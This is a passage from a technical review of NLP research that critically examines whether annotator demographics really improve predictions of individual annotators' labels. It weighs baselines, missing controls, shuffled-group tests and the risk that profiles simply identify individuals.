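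Even a useless attribute should not raise the error from 0.88 to 1.0, because the model can learn to ignore it. Four of the single-feature models (gender, LGBT status, social media use and opinion of technology) have identical published scores on all three of the study's measures. This would happen if training had failed and the models predicted nearly the same rating for every comment. Fleisig and colleagues give one figure per model, with no spread over repeated runs. A difference of 0.09 between a single pair of runs is weak evidence when adding an input can coincide with a 0.12 rise in error, so much of the evidence for a gain comes from the agreement with *Jury Learning*.

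### Why annotator IDs helped one model and hurt another

The two studies reported opposite effects from adding annotator IDs. In *Jury Learning*, adding them to the group information lowered the error from 0.81 to 0.61. In the study by Fleisig and colleagues, adding them to demographics raised the error from 0.79 to 0.85.

Fleisig and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing queer and trans status, two attributes that *Jury Learning* had not used. With demographics only, their model did better than the *Jury Learning* model, at 0.77 against 0.81 (lower is better). With demographics and annotator IDs, it did much worse, at 0.80 against 0.61.

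The most likely explanation is how each model represents an annotator's ID. *Jury Learning* gives each annotator a separate vector of 32 numbers, learned from that person's ratings. Fleisig and colleagues put the ID in front of the text, so RoBERTa processes it as language. A pretrained language model has already learned what a phrase such as "has a bachelor's degree" means, but not what an arbitrary identifier stands for, and about 20 ratings provide little data for learning that. Fleisig and colleagues similarly suggest that their model makes good use of text but poor use of categories without meaningful wording.

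The data they used had no annotator identifiers, so they assigned an ID to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. The ID adds no information once the model has all those answers, yet including it raised the error from 0.69 to 0.74. The conflict therefore concerns how to encode an ID, and is not evidence that personal rating habits are unimportant.

### Small gains on irony and sarcasm

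Sanghani and colleagues compared their McMaster system with a text-only RoBERTa on all four datasets of the 2025 shared task. Lower scores are better throughout. The scale of the soft-label distances varies by dataset, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and target | Most frequent label | Text-only RoBERTa | With demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (MultiPICo), soft label | 0.518 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
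| Irony, individual labels | 0.316 | 0.318 | 0.311 |
| Sarcasm, soft label | 1.169 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| Sarcasm, individual labels | 0.238 | 0.225 | 0.213 |
| Paraphrase, soft label | 3.23 | 1.64 | 1.610 |
| Paraphrase, individual labels | 0.360 | 0.380 | 0.200 |
| Inference, soft label | 0.590 | 0.645 | 0.640 |
| Inference, individual labels | 0.340 | 0.350 | 0.340 |

The demographic model did better than the text-only model in all eight rows. On individual irony labels the gain was 0.007, roughly seven more correct labels per thousand. The text-only model did slightly worse there than a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. Leonardelli and colleagues ranked the competing systems with a significance test, and the McMaster entry shared a rank with this baseline on this task. Only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline.

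On sarcasm, the gain for individual ratings was 0.012 of the scale's range, or 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Here the official ranking did place the McMaster system above the most-frequent-label baseline. Age and gender were the only attributes available. The error was 0.216 with age alone, 0.215 with gender alone and 0.213 with both.

Age or gender alone achieved most of the total gain, whereas their gains should roughly add up if each supplied separate information. The two may overlap in what they predict, although there is no obvious reason why an annotator's age should reveal their gender. Most of the improvement could also have come from something else that all the demographic versions shared.

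The two systems compared may have differed in their text encoders as well as in demographic input. The McMaster system uses RoBERTa-Large, and the paper calls its text-only comparison "RoBERTa base". That is the usual name of a smaller model in the same family, but it could also mean plain RoBERTa-Large without demographics. If it was the smaller model, the effect of adding demographics cannot be separated from the effect of using a larger encoder.

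Hundreds of annotators with varied profiles labeled the irony and sarcasm datasets, so demographics could still plausibly explain the gains there. The McMaster system ends in a linear layer, so any real demographic gain on these two datasets must come almost entirely from a base-rate shift. Sanghani and colleagues attribute the largest gains to nationality and ethnicity, but that interpretation depends on what those attributes measure.

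On the leaderboard, a team called PromotionGo reached a soft-label distance of 0.428 on irony without annotator features, against 0.439 for McMaster (lower is better). PromotionGo varied the training texts, matched its loss function to the official measure and averaged several models. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, and removing the demographics from its input had a negligible effect.

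### A gain from a constant

The paraphrase results look like the strongest in the McMaster paper, but they are also the clearest case of a gain that demographics cannot explain. The dataset has 500 pairs of questions, and the same four people rated every pair from −5 (completely different in meaning) to 5 (the same). Sanghani and colleagues trained one model with several attributes and others with one attribute each.

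| Model | Soft-label distance | Error on individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only RoBERTa | 1.64 | 0.380 |
| Submitted system, four attributes | 1.610 | 0.200 |
| Age only | 1.118 | 0.190 |
| Gender only | 1.145 | 0.188 |
| Education only | 1.114 | 0.250 |

The education-only model cut the soft-label distance by about a third. Its average error on an individual rating fell from 3.8 to 2.5 points on a scale spanning ten points. However, all four annotators were master's students.

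"Education" therefore has the same value for every annotator and every pair of questions. Let c be the learned vector for "master's student". In the notation used earlier, the model computes

logits = W_t h(x) + W_d c + b = W_t h(x) + b′,

where b′ = W_d c + b is a constant. A text-only model already has a constant of this kind and can learn the same value. Layer normalisation doesn't change the conclusion, because the same eight numbers enter it every time.

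Something else must have produced the difference between 1.64 and 1.114. This conclusion follows from comparing Sanghani and colleagues' scores with their description of the annotators, but they do not draw it themselves. They call it surprising that some single-attribute models beat their submission, and take this as a sign that a demographic model could do even better.

The paper describes several possible causes of the gain. For this dataset, the system also received 384 numbers from Sentence-BERT, an encoder designed to measure whether sentences have similar meanings, which is very close to the task itself. If the text-only model lacked these numbers, they could account for much of the gain. The possible difference in RoBERTa's size could also have contributed here. Chance may be another factor, since the test set is only a portion of 500 pairs and the paper gives one score per model.

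The lower errors on individual ratings could have another cause. The system predicts the ratings of all four annotators at once, with a separate output for each. If each output always belongs to the same person, the model can learn that person's habits without any description of that person. According to another team in the shared task, one of the four annotators prefers positive ratings, and a single constant added to that annotator's output would capture much of such a habit.

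This design raises a doubt about age and gender as well. Those attributes differ between the four annotators, but the same four profiles are used for every pair of questions. If the model receives all four profiles and predicts all four ratings in one pass, its demographic input is constant. The large differences between the models in the table, with soft-label distances from 1.114 to 1.610, would then have nothing to do with demographic information.

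The inference dataset also has four annotators, but their education varies, as one is a postdoctoral researcher and the other three are master's students. On this dataset, the education-only model did worse than the text-only model, with a soft-label distance of 0.650 against 0.645 and an error on individual labels of 0.400 against 0.350. Education thus appeared to hurt predictions here, although it had appeared to help where all annotators had the same education.

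To measure a demographic gain on the paraphrase data, the researchers would need a text-only model with the same RoBERTa, Sentence-BERT features and four outputs. The closest model in the paper is the education-only one. Measured against that model, neither age nor gender improved the soft-label predictions, and the submitted system with four attributes was much worse.

### More labels or more information about annotators

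A model that uses annotator demographics usually learns from several labels for each text. If its baseline learns from one aggregated label, the comparison mixes the effect of demographics with that of richer training data. Tahaei and Bergler's sexism experiments show both effects.

The attention model, AWAN, was trained on six labels for each tweet. The single-task baseline was trained only on the majority label, and its training data excluded tweets with tied votes. In predicting the majority label, the baseline had a macro F1 of 0.80. AWAN reached 0.83 with one row for each actual annotator and 0.81 with one row for each of the 48 possible profiles. These scores are averages over five runs with different random seeds, and the reported spread is about 0.01 or less, so the gain of 0.03 is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

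The other baseline, a multi-task model, was trained on all six labels without demographics. It has six classifiers, one for each position in the list of labels. A different group of six people labelled each set of tweets, so the first position holds labels from different people across the data. This makes the model close to a proper text-only baseline. It scored 0.75 on individual labels, while the two versions of AWAN scored 0.74 and 0.75.

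Demographics brought no measurable gain in the comparison that best isolates their effect. Tahaei and Bergler suggest that the improvement comes from training on several labels rather than from demographics alone. A majority vote over the multi-task model's six predictions would test this, but they report no majority-label score for that model. If that score were also 0.83, demographics would have contributed nothing to the main result.

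The errors on majority labels also suggest that part of the gain came from AWAN classifying more tweets as sexist, which it did at every level of agreement. Where all six annotators agreed, AWAN found 88% of the sexist tweets and the single-task model found 80%, but AWAN's precision was 95% against 98%. Where two annotators dissented, AWAN found 60% against 49%, again with slightly lower precision. F1 rose most on these divided tweets, from 0.58 to 0.65. Lowering the single-task model's threshold for "sexist" would also have traded some precision for recall, without using any information about the annotators.

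*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* also reports consistent gains over text-only models. One of its baselines was trained on aggregated labels and performed poorly, which the paper attributes to the aggregation.

### A revised system against its predecessor

The Rochester team's improvement is larger. Sawkar and colleagues revised their system after the shared task ended, and its soft-label distance on MultiPICo fell from 0.54 to 0.45. Its error on individual labels fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31.

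They replaced annotator IDs with encoded descriptions of the annotators, but they also changed the text encoders, experimented with new loss functions and searched for better training settings. They acknowledge that they cannot isolate what each change contributed because they ran no full ablation, a series of tests that removes one component at a time. The older system also used the annotator's identity, so the comparison measures the combined effect of replacing IDs with profiles and making the other changes. It does not directly measure how much profiles improve on text alone.

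The older system had plenty of room for improvement, since its distance of 0.54 on irony was worse than the 0.52 from always submitting the most frequent distribution. The revised system's 0.45 matches, to two decimal places, the score of McMaster's text-only RoBERTa. The revised system still recognised only 116 of the 803 ironic cases in the development data, up from 92.

Most of the Rochester improvement probably came from changes other than the demographics. On the sarcasm data, where the new descriptions contained only age and gender, the distance fell by 0.58, from 1.45 to 0.87. Sanghani and colleagues added the same two attributes to RoBERTa on the same dataset and gained 0.018. The systems differ, so the comparison is rough, but the first improvement is about thirty times the second.

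### Demographic experts with annotator vectors

Xu and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison. They published their mixture-of-experts model, DEM-MoE, at the ACL conference in July 2026 and tested it on the Kumar toxicity data, the safety ratings in DICES-350 and the offensiveness and politeness ratings in POPQUORN. They also collected a new dataset in which 589 people read excerpts from conversations between doctors and men with prostate cancer. Each person imagined being the patient and rated how informative and supportive the doctor was, and how open the doctor was to the patient's opinions.

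Xu and colleagues calculated the mean absolute error separately for each demographic attribute. DEM-MoE had the lowest error on toxicity for every attribute. It also had the lowest error on offensiveness for every attribute except race, and on the doctor ratings for every attribute except gender, where it tied for lowest. Results were more mixed on politeness, and a fine-tuned Llama model did better on safety.

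What these comparisons isolate depends on the competitor, because the models received different information:

| Competitor | Text | Annotator vector or ID | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | yes | no | no |
| Matrix factorisation | no | yes | no |
| Annotation and annotator embeddings | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuned Llama | yes | no | yes |
| Jury Learning design | yes | yes | yes |
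| DEM-MoE | yes | yes | yes |

The last two models receive the same kinds of information, so comparing them tests the architecture. The result supports the claim that experts can use this information better than the cross layers do, particularly on toxicity, where the Jury Learning design performed poorly. It doesn't show whether the demographics helped, because both models had them. The model with annotation and annotator embeddings lacks demographics but also has a different architecture, so comparing it with DEM-MoE doesn't isolate the effect of demographics either. Measuring that effect would require a version of DEM-MoE without the demographic vector, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

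They argue that size does not explain DEM-MoE's success, because it has 2.5 million trainable parameters while the Llama model has 3.4 million and ModernBERT has 395 million. But their version of Jury Learning, the competitor most similar to DEM-MoE, has only 0.5 million, so size could still give DEM-MoE an advantage over it.

Matrix factorisation predicted the doctor ratings better than Llama, which received both the text and a description of the annotator. Matrix factorisation never reads the text and instead learns a vector for each annotator and each item from past ratings. Because the test excerpts were new, it had little to rely on except each annotator's general tendencies. Some of the attributes in this dataset are not demographic in the usual sense, such as how often people see a doctor, how much they trust doctors and whether they believe that their ethnic group receives fair treatment.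 A gain on these data could therefore come from attitudes and experience rather than demographics.

Xu and colleagues find that DEM-MoE does best where annotators disagree a lot and demographics are strongly related to ratings. They measure the strength of that relation by the size of regression coefficients, which shows how far groups differ but not how much knowing an annotator's group reduces prediction error. The safety data fit their account, since demographics had the weakest relation to ratings there and the model's experts specialised little. But the pattern is tentative because it rests on only five datasets.

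### The comparisons side by side

In most of these tests, the majority of annotators also appeared in the training data, and no study in the table reports a shuffled control. The last column lists the other controls needed to credit the improvement to demographics.

| Study | Split | Baseline | Reported result | Missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jury Learning*, groups only | New comments, mostly familiar annotators | Classifier trained on aggregated ratings | Error 0.90 to 0.81 | Same architecture without groups; IDs without groups |
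| Fleisig and colleagues, demographics only | New comments, mostly familiar annotators | Same encoder trained on average ratings | Error 0.88 to 0.79 | Repeated runs; effective ID baseline |
| Sanghani and colleagues, irony | Instance split | Text-only RoBERTa, possibly a smaller version | Error 0.318 to 0.311 | Confirmed same encoder; ID baseline; repeated runs |
| Sanghani and colleagues, paraphrase, education only | Instance split, same four annotators | Text-only RoBERTa | Distance 1.64 to 1.114 from a constant feature | Text-only model with the same text features and four outputs |
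| Tahaei and Bergler, majority labels | New tweets | Single-task model trained on majority labels | F1 0.80 to 0.83 | Majority vote of the multi-task model |
| Tahaei and Bergler, individual labels | New tweets | Multi-task model without demographics | F1 0.75 to 0.74 or 0.75 | ID baseline |
| Sawkar and colleagues, irony | Instance split | Their earlier system, with IDs | Distance 0.54 to 0.45 | Text-only baseline; ablation of each change |
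| Xu and colleagues | New texts; 40% to 92% annotator overlap | Five other kinds of model | Lowest error for most attributes on three of five datasets | DEM-MoE without demographics |

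## Group patterns or recognised individuals

In most of the comparisons above, the test annotators also appeared in training, so the gains could come from group patterns or from recognising individuals. Only group patterns can help predict labels from annotators who were not in the training data, and how much they can help depends on how much the groups differ.

### How far groups differ

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five were vulgar. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 on average and white annotators rated them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Women rated these posts 0.32 standard deviations higher than men did.

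Groups that differ by this much still overlap heavily. If the ratings in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the probability that a randomly chosen Black annotator gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen white annotator is

Φ(0.30 / √2) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no difference between the groups, it would be 0.50.

For two groups that make up shares p and q of the annotators, with a standardised difference d between them, group membership explains d² / (d² + 1/(pq)) of the variance. By this formula, race explains about 1% of the variance in annotators' average ratings of the anti-Black posts, partly because only 13% of the annotators were Black. Gender explains about 2.5%. Scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs correlated with the ratings at −0.51, which means they explain 26% of the variance.

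The differences also depend on the text. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in their ratings of the posts in African American English. Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37) but the vulgar posts as more offensive (0.17), so a single base-rate shift cannot represent both differences. In a second study by Sap and colleagues, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, neither race nor gender was significantly associated with ratings of anti-Black posts.

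Pei and Jurgens found a racial difference of similar size on ordinary Reddit comments. On an offensiveness scale from 1 to 5, Black annotators rated the same comment 0.29 points higher than white annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men and women differed by 0.02 points, which was not significant.

Their regression allows for differences between comments but not for lasting differences between individual annotators. Each person rated 50 comments, so a few unusually severe people in a small group can look like a group effect. If lasting differences between annotators make up a share ρ of the variation left after accounting for the comment, the standard error of a group coefficient should be larger by a factor of roughly √(1 + 49ρ). The published difference between Black and Asian annotators is 0.184, with a standard error of 0.045.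 This difference stops being significant at the 5% level once ρ exceeds about 0.07, a modest value given how much annotators vary in severity. The group differences may still be real, but the published p-values overstate the evidence for them.

Biester, Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* by keeping each person's labels together. They reassigned whole annotators at random to two groups, up to 10,000 times, and counted how often the random groups differed more than the men and women did. Of the four tasks they tested (emotion in headlines, word similarity, sentiment, and inference between sentences), only sentiment showed a significant difference in the overall distribution of labels, with men choosing the intermediate labels more often. Women did not agree significantly more with other women than with men.

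Biester and colleagues warn against extending this result to all tasks or groups. One of their four tests also had little chance of detecting a difference, because only three men and three women labelled the headlines. There are 20 ways to assign six people to two groups of three, and swapping the groups doesn't change the size of the difference. Even the largest possible difference would therefore occur in 2 of the 20 assignments, a probability of 0.10.

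Small groups can also produce apparent effects. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 people labelled posts about the 2024 US election. The strongest demographic association was between political ideology and the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label, squaring V gives the share of variance that the groups explain, here about 7%. But only one annotator was "very conservative" and only three were Republicans, so the association could reflect the habits of a few people rather than a political pattern.

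### How much of the variation annotator variables explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, applied the same linear regression analysis to ten datasets. The regression predicts each label from the annotator's recorded characteristics and gives each text its own average. It divides the variance in the labels into what the annotator characteristics explain, what the text explains and what neither explains.

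The annotator variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The table gives six of the datasets. Its last column, calculated from their figures, shows how far the annotator variables could reduce the root-mean-square error of a model that already predicted each text's average perfectly. The reduction is 1 − √[U / (A + U)], where A is the share of variance that the annotator variables explain and U is the unexplained share.

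| Dataset | Annotator variables | Text | Unexplained | Largest reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, toxicity | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| EPIC, irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% | 6% |
| Sap, toxicity | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% | 5% |
| Díaz, sentiment | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% | 3% |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 2% |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% | 1% |

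The variables for the Kumar, Sap and sentiment data include attitudes, and those for the Kumar data also include behaviour, so demographics alone would explain less there. Hu and Collier found that demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Such variables can therefore be very informative, but they explain much less of the variance in these datasets' labels.

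These percentages could be too low because the regression leaves out interactions, such as an age effect that differs between men and women, or the opposite effects of conservatism on anti-Black and vulgar posts. They could also be too high, because a regression with many variables can fit chance patterns. When Hu and Collier repeated the analysis on a sample of 600 instances from the Kumar data, the explained share rose from 10.6% to 20%, as overfitting would produce.

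Fleisig and colleagues reduced the mean absolute error on the Kumar data by about 10% with demographics alone, more than the 7% that the regression in the table implies for demographics, attitudes and behaviour together. The comparison is loose because the error measures differ. A neural network could achieve the larger reduction by using interactions that the regression lacks or by recognising individual annotators from their profiles.

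### Attributing polarised labels to groups

An average effect can hide sharp disagreements over particular texts. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) therefore studied texts on which annotators split into camps. To measure polarisation, they start at the tallest bar in the histogram of ratings, move outward to find the largest rise from one bar to the next, and divide that rise by the tallest bar's height. A histogram with one peak scores 0, and one with two separate peaks of equal height scores 1.

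For each demographic group, they compared polarisation among its members with the average polarisation P_random in random groups of matching size:

score = (P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random).

If men and women label in opposing ways, annotators of the same gender agree with each other, so polarisation is lower within each gender than within random groups.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used only the labels related to racism from the two DICES datasets, and ethnicity had the largest scores in both. Even these scores were small on a scale from −1 to 1. In the set of 350 conversations, they were −0.04 for African American annotators and 0.07 for Asian annotators. In the larger set, the significant scores for ethnic groups ranged from −0.13 to 0.09. The score for African American annotators was 0.21 in the Kumar data, and no ethnic group had a significant score in the data of Sap and colleagues.

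The sign of these scores is hard to interpret. Under the published formula, a positive score means that a group's members are more divided among themselves than random groups are, but the paper explains it as disagreement with other annotators. The score for African American annotators is negative in one DICES set and positive in the other. The significance test is lenient because it compares the observed score with the mean of the random scores. Drawing more random groups makes that mean more precise, so even a tiny difference eventually becomes significant.

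Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found comments in the Kumar and Sap data that stayed polarised however the annotators were grouped. This can happen simply because a comment has few ratings. If five people answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of them still produce at least two peaks. The researchers estimate that about 20 annotators per text are enough for reliable attribution, but most texts in these datasets have five or six.

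### The ecological fallacy and the value of group averages

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the average of their group. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, for example, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts higher on average than white annotators did. Under the normal distributions assumed above, however, the white annotator would give the higher rating in about 42% of pairs of one Black and one white annotator.

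A group average can still improve a prediction when a model knows nothing else about the annotator. It becomes less useful as the model sees more of that person's own labels. Suppose the model has n earlier labels from an annotator, adjusted for differences between texts. Let λ be the variance of the remaining noise in a single label, divided by the variance of lasting differences between members of the same group. The best linear estimate of the annotator's general tendency is then

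w × (own average) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = n / (n + λ).

With λ = 4, the group average has all the weight when there are no earlier labels, half after four labels and about 10% after 35. After 35 labels, a group difference of 0.29 points would move the estimate by only 0.03 points. Demographics should therefore add little to a model whose input includes each annotator's identity and which has a few dozen labels from each.

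### A test with shuffled groups

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics improve a model that already distinguishes individual annotators. They used 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 annotators from the Kumar data. The baseline model had a shared RoBERTa text encoder and a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator.

They then inserted a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the heads. They built separate models for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. In the age model, for example, all annotators aged 25 to 34 shared one layer. A third version was a shuffled control, in which they randomly reassigned annotators to groups while keeping the relative group sizes.

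The table shows macro F1, multiplied by 100, for some of the groups. Each score is an average over three rounds of four-fold cross-validation.

| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.50 | 64.94 | 65.24 |

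None of the differences was significant. For the youngest group, real age groups raised the score by 1.05 points and random groups raised it by 1.13. Without the shuffled control, the 1.05-point increase could have been mistaken for a demographic gain.

The design left little room for a gain. Let h be the text vector, w_j the weights in annotator j's head and W_g the matrix of the group layer. The group layer is linear, so the annotator's score is

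w_jᵀ (W_g h) = (W_gᵀ w_j)ᵀ h.

The expression in brackets is another vector of weights, which annotator j's own head could have learned without the group layer. The group layers can therefore help only by using each annotator's labels to improve predictions for others in the same group.

The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that group layers for single attributes do not improve a model that already has a head for every annotator. It doesn't contradict the gain in *Jury Learning*, which came from adding group information to a classifier that had no information about the annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues point out this difference and acknowledge that single attributes may be too coarse, since being a man can mean different things at different levels of education.

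### Attributes against identifiers in five datasets

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues combined age, gender, race and education, and replaced the separate heads with written descriptions. Their data contain 147,297 labels by 2,614 annotators, covering the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. They trained Llama 3 8B with four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with attributes, the text with an annotator ID, and the text with both. They ran each setting with 30 random seeds.

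The paper shows the F1 scores only in charts, but on the instance split the inputs ranked in the same order for every task. Adding attributes to the text raised the scores, and adding IDs instead raised them much more. Adding attributes to IDs made no substantial difference, as the formula for w would predict for annotators with dozens of labels. A smaller experiment with another model, Mistral 7B, gave the same order on the two tasks it covered, intimacy and offensiveness.

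These results also qualify the earlier finding by Fleisig and colleagues that written IDs made predictions worse, because IDs given to Llama 3 as text improved its predictions. Llama 3 is much larger than RoBERTa, and most annotators in these datasets gave at least twice as many labels as those in the Kumar data, so it had more opportunity to learn what each ID stood for.

On the annotator split, where every test annotator was new, adding attributes to the text improved predictions negligibly. IDs did not help either, as expected. Attributes had improved predictions only for annotators seen in training.

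Orlikowski and colleagues then returned to the instance split to see whose labels the attributes had helped predict. They compared annotators whose combination of four attributes was unique in the test set with annotators who had the most common combinations. Predictions improved most for annotators with unique profiles and showed no consistent or substantial gain for those with common profiles, as expected if the model uses profiles to identify individual annotators.

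Group patterns could also explain this comparison. In four of the five datasets, the ten most common profiles all belong to white annotators, while many of the unique profiles belong to people from smaller groups. A text-only model mostly learns how the majority labels, so demographic information can improve its predictions more for everyone else. If the model had learned that Black annotators tend to give higher ratings, the improvement would also appear mainly among people with rare profiles.

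The annotator split helps decide between the two explanations. A rule about Black annotators should also improve predictions for new Black annotators, whereas recognising individuals should not. The gain disappeared for new annotators, so recognition is the better explanation. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention the possibility that people with rare profiles have had more formative experiences, which would make their attributes more informative. They did not test shuffled profiles, which would have removed the demographic meaning but still let the model recognise people.

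The number of people in each dataset limits what the result on new annotators can show.

| Task | Labels per annotator | People with the most common profile | Training annotators (annotator split) | Test annotators (annotator split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 48 | 16 | 182 | 53 |
| Offensiveness | 50 | 17 | 183 | 53 |
| Politeness | 50 | 24 | 354 | 102 |
| Safety | 350 | 6 | 86 | 25 |
| Sentiment | 41 | 86 | 1,036 | 297 |

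A model can learn a group pattern only from the members of that group in the training data. With 86 or 183 people divided by age, gender, race and education, many groups contain only a handful. The confidence intervals come from repeated training runs, so they don't measure how much the result depends on which 25 or 53 people were in the test set. The experiment shows that the model did not learn useful group patterns from data of this size, but such patterns may still exist. Other studies report that demographics help with new annotators under some conditions.

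### How many people share a profile in MultiPICo

All the annotators in the 2025 experiments were in the United States, and their profiles did not include nationality. The irony dataset MultiPICo has a much more international group of annotators, which creates more possible profiles. The five attributes that the McMaster system uses have 5, 3, 6, 23 and 7 values, so the number of possible combinations is

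5 × 3 × 6 × 23 × 7 = 14,490.

MultiPICo has 506 annotators, so at least 13,984 of these 14,490 combinations (97%) have no annotator. If every combination were equally likely, each annotator would share a profile with an average of 505 / 14,490 ≈ 0.03 others, so almost all annotators would have a unique profile.

Real annotators are unevenly spread across categories, which makes shared profiles more common. Suppose two random annotators have the same age group 30% of the time, the same gender 45%, the same ethnicity 40%, the same country of residence 15% and the same employment status 30%. If the attributes are independent, all five match 0.24% of the time, and the average annotator shares a profile with about 1.2 others. The count of 14,490 therefore shows that profiles can identify most annotators (a privacy risk as well as a problem for evaluation), but not how many they do identify.

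A model also needs a suitable design to use this information. The McMaster system ends in a linear layer, so apart from the small effect of layer normalisation, it adds up one contribution for each attribute. For a choice between two labels, these contributions and the constant amount to 40 independent numbers:

1 + 4 + 2 + 5 + 22 + 6 = 40.

McMaster's model cannot learn the separate habits of 506 annotators with 40 numbers. It could still recognise an annotator who is the only one living in a particular country, but not one with an unusual combination of common attributes. Recognition is therefore a weaker explanation for McMaster's small gain on irony than for gains from models with hidden layers.

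The Rochester system uses fuller descriptions of annotators and nonlinear layers, so it can learn the habits of a person who is identifiable only by their full combination of demographic traits. MultiPICo provides about 186 labels per annotator to learn from.

### The case for richer profiles

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Leixin Zhang and Çağrı Çöltekin argue instead that demographics contribute substantially when a model receives many attributes together. Their best model, which learns to place people who label alike close together, reached an F1 of 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity. A model with a separate head for each annotator and no demographics reached 0.608 and 0.543.

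They attribute the 2023 null result to the use of a separate head for each annotator, which left each head with too few labels to learn from. Their data make this plausible. The hate speech training set has 22,942 labels by 2,315 annotators, so each head has to learn 256 weights from about ten labels. In the 2023 experiment, each head had about 17 training labels, and any information from the group layers had to pass through these poorly trained heads.

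This objection does not apply to the 2025 experiments, which used no separate heads and combined four attributes. Both papers found a gain from profiles when annotators were familiar, but they disagree about what produces it.

Zhang and Çöltekin did not run the controls needed to attribute the gain to demographics. Their text-only model was trained on majority labels, and they did not shuffle the profiles. They used annotator identity only in the separate heads, which they consider unsuitable when each person has so few labels.

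The choice of text encoder also changes the result considerably. The table compares their main results, which use Sentence-BERT, with additional results for BERT and RoBERTa. F1 is for the "hate" or "toxic" class only. The last row is calculated from the label counts in their test sets.

| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Text only, BERT | 0.698 | 0.593 |
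| Text only, RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.613 |
| Separate heads, Sentence-BERT | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Learned profile vectors, Sentence-BERT | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| Learned profile vectors, BERT | 0.708 | 0.629 |
| Learned profile vectors, RoBERTa | 0.710 | 0.645 |
| Always "hate" or "toxic" | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The text-only model with Sentence-BERT had learned almost nothing about hate speech. When it predicted "hate", it was right 43.8% of the time, only slightly above the 42.6% of all test labels that were "hate". The model with separate heads barely beat always predicting "hate". The rise from 0.608 to 0.725 therefore starts from a very weak baseline.

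With RoBERTa, the gain on hate speech shrinks to 0.008, which is smaller than the standard deviations of the scores between runs (0.017 and 0.029). Comparing the best model of each kind, regardless of encoder, gives a gain of 0.023. The evidence is better on toxicity, where learned profile vectors improved on text alone by 0.036 with BERT and 0.032 with RoBERTa. These gains are large compared with the variation between runs, but they could come partly from training on individual labels instead of majority labels.

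Recognising individual annotators could also contribute to the gains. Zhang and Çöltekin split the data by text, so annotators can appear in both the training and test sets. Of the 2,316 annotators in the hate speech data, 2,315 are in the training set, so at most one of the 2,263 test annotators is new. For toxicity, the categories with reported results allow 315,000 combinations of eight attributes, far more than the 4,408 annotators. With so many possible profiles, the learned vectors can act much like annotator IDs.

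As further evidence for demographics, Zhang and Çöltekin examine which annotators' vectors are close together. In the hate speech data, 63% of an annotator's nearest neighbours have the same level of education, compared with 24% expected by chance. They interpret this as a strong association between education and labelling. But the model computes each vector from the annotator's profile, which includes education, so people with the same education would tend to be close together even if their labels were random. A fairer comparison would use vectors from a model trained on shuffled labels.

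There is still good reason to test richer profiles. The profiles in this study include political ideology, which the 2025 experiments lacked, and Sap and colleagues found a stronger association with politics than with race. The toxicity data would allow a direct test, because 891 of the 2,656 annotators in the test set do not appear in training. Scoring them separately would show whether the gain of about 0.03 extends to new annotators.

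## Whether the gains carry over to new annotators

A deployed system has to predict how people who labelled none of its training data would label new items. These people may come from the same pool as the training annotators, such as the same crowdworking platform in the same year, or from a different pool or a country that the training data doesn't cover. Almost all the evidence concerns new people from the same pool.

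### What an annotator split demands of the data

An instance split can't test any of these cases, because the test annotators also appear in the training data. An annotator split can test the first, but it uses up data quickly. Suppose a researcher holds out 15% of the annotators and 15% of the texts, so that both are new at test time. The test set can then include only the labels that held-out annotators gave to held-out texts, about 2% of all labels. About 72% remain for training, and the rest can't be used for either.

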